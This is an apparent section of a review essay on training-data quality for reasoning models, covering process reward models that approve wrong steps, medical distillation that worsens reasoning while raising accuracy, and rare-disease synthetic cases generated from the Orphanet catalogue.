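### Credit for plausible wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, worry about the opposite mistake, approving wrong steps. In PRM800K, 73.1 percent of steps are correct but only 14.2 percent of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong even though most of its other steps may be correct. A grader trained on such data becomes biased toward approving steps. One Qwen grader approved 95 percent of correct steps and also 69 percent of wrong ones.

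Agrawal and colleagues instead train the grader on pairs of possible next steps after the same partial solution, one right and one wrong:

loss = −log σ(score of right step − score of wrong step)

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. To get more wrong steps without new human labels, they take a later step from the same solution and present it too early. The share of wrong steps that the grader approved fell from 69.3 to 47.1 percent. The extra examples may have a cost for unusual methods, though. A step that jumps ahead can be mathematically true, and a grader trained to reject such steps might also reject a shorter solution that gets there legitimately.

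They also argue that approving wrong solutions does more damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a developer samples a very large number of solutions and picks one that the grader approves. If a share p of the solutions is right, and the grader approves every right one and a share α of the wrong ones, then

chance that the pick is right = p / [p + (1 − p)α]

With p at 10 percent and α at 50 percent, this is 18 percent, and more sampling does not improve it. If the grader never approves a wrong solution but rejects some right ones, the chance approaches 100 percent as the number of samples increases.

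That argument is sound for someone who needs one right answer, but not for someone building a varied dataset. A grader that approves every correct halving solution and rejects every adding solution would pick a right answer every time, but the dataset would contain only one method.

### Right answers with worse reasoning in medicine

Checking only the final answer to a multiple-choice medical question leaves much of the reasoning unchecked. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. The student's accuracy on 1,273 test questions, by majority vote over 64 samples, rose from 74.7 to 84.4 percent.

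Then they had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge one trace per question. They gave it the question, the right answer and one step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and judge only the facts. A clinical expert separately checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentage of steps with errors, leaving out steps the judge was unsure about.

| Steps checked | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
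|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| The 784 questions that both versions of the student answered correctly | 22.1 | 37.5 | – |
| Clinical expert's sample | 27.4 | 40.7 | 2.4 |

The exact percentages depend on the judge. With other judges and prompts, the overall increase ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points.

The second row matters most for training data because answer filtering would keep all those traces. If this student became the next teacher, more than a third of the steps in its "correct" traces would contain errors. Errors rose most, from 31.1 to 61.8 percent, in steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses, which is also where a rare disease would come up.

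The audit measures accuracy, not variety. A student could name the same three common diseases for every patient and describe each one perfectly, or consider a wide range and get the details wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that distillation turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the right answer had already been the student's second most common choice. Of the 48 questions where the right answer had never appeared in 64 samples, the student gained only seven. Most of the improvement therefore came from reordering answers the student already gave.

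The same training reduced errors in a Mistral model that started with much lower accuracy, and it did not raise the Qwen student's error rate on school science questions. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is highest when a short answer gives little information about the reasoning behind it and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style but lacks the expert's knowledge.

### Building rare cases from a catalogue

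Rare cases are easier to count in medicine than in mathematics, because catalogues list the known rare diseases and estimate how common many of them are. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one of these catalogues to build training data. They started with 49,170 real cases from published reports, which covered only 3.5 percent of ultra-rare diseases (those that affect fewer than one person in a million). Adding 104,666 synthetic cases raised coverage to 32.84 percent.

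The share in the published reports is probably higher than 3.5 percent. The team set aside up to three cases of each disease for testing, so a disease with three reports or fewer had none left for training.

The synthetic cases draw on Orphanet, a catalogue that lists the features of each disease and roughly how often patients have them. For each disease the team made up to 30 cases:

1. A program picks up to three of the disease's common features.
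2. It adds each other feature with a probability that depends on how often patients have it.
3. It replaces some features with vaguer terms, swaps in a few from similar diseases, and sometimes drops up to half of the longer lists, as real records are often vague and incomplete.
4. GPT-4o writes a patient's story from the list without knowing the name of the disease, which makes a textbook description less likely.
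5. GPT-4o then gets the name and corrects anything implausible.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for each case. If its diagnosis was wrong, it received the correct diagnosis and tried again, so difficult cases had a second chance to pass the answer filter.

A model asked only to invent patients with rare diseases would probably keep producing the most familiar ones. Here the diseases come from the catalogue, and the model only writes them up. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) draw the same distinction in their survey, *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*: sampling from an explicit set of scenarios lets the designer control coverage, which otherwise depends on the model's habits. Like fresh data, the catalogue also limits losses over repeated rounds, because a disease that one model no longer produces is still on the list for the next dataset.

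To test the synthetic cases, Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller 14-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of real and synthetic cases. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's first five suggestions. Training on synthetic cases alone gave 39.08 percent accuracy, compared with 37.58 percent for real cases alone. Adding synthetic cases to the real ones raised accuracy on ultra-rare diseases by 7.32 percentage points. Accuracy kept rising as the number of synthetic cases per disease grew from one to 30.

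The full synthetic set is more than twice as large as the real one and covers more diseases, so this doesn't show that a synthetic case is as good as a real one. But the test cases were real, and the pattern was similar on hospital records from outside the training data. That is stronger evidence than usual in this field, since Apartsin and Aperstein found that most studies test on synthetic data. There is no comparison with cases that a model invented freely, so nobody knows how much of the gain is due to the catalogue.

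The full 32-billion-parameter model also helped doctors. In a randomised trial that 76 doctors completed, those who could use the model alongside internet search diagnosed 49 percent of rare-disease cases correctly, compared with 28 percent for those with internet search alone. But doctors with the model were highly confident in 66 percent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27 percent for those without it.

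### What a catalogue leaves out

Nearly 2,000 rare diseases still have no training cases because too little is known about their features. These are likely to be among the rarest, so the method provides no cases where they are most needed.

Patients with none of a disease's common features will also hardly ever appear, because the first step gives every synthetic patient some of those features if the catalogue lists any. The second step draws features independently, so if half of all patients have one feature and the other half have another, a quarter of the lists will contain both, although no real patient does. GPT-4o may correct some of these combinations when it is given the name of the disease, but it could also turn an unusual patient into a typical one.

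Such patients appear to be common. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis in Rare Diseases*, examined 4,306 hospital records of patients with confirmed rare diseases. In 2,368 of them, or 55 percent, software found at most one feature that a standard database lists for the disease. The software needed exact matches, so it surely missed some features, and the true share is probably lower.

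The list of features left out much of the useful evidence. Their own model's first diagnosis was right for 68.4 percent of patients when given the full record, but for only 19.2 percent when given only the extracted features. The full records also contain family history, scans, the course of the disease and the response to treatment. GPT-4o can make up such details for a synthetic patient, but the Orphanet feature list gives it little to base them on. In *SYNRARE*, Truong and Röttger (2026) make a similar point about patient records generated by fixed rules, which follow "idealized" disease courses without the gaps and confusing details of real ones. Real case reports are therefore still needed for the diseases that have them, and catalogue cases are most useful for the rest.

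There appears to be no comparable count for law. Law has no equivalent of Orphanet that lists rare situations and their frequencies, and continuation labels are hard to make when lawyers disagree about the right outcome. A developer could use the exceptions in a statute as a list and write several problems for each, but would need lawyers to say how the exceptions apply.
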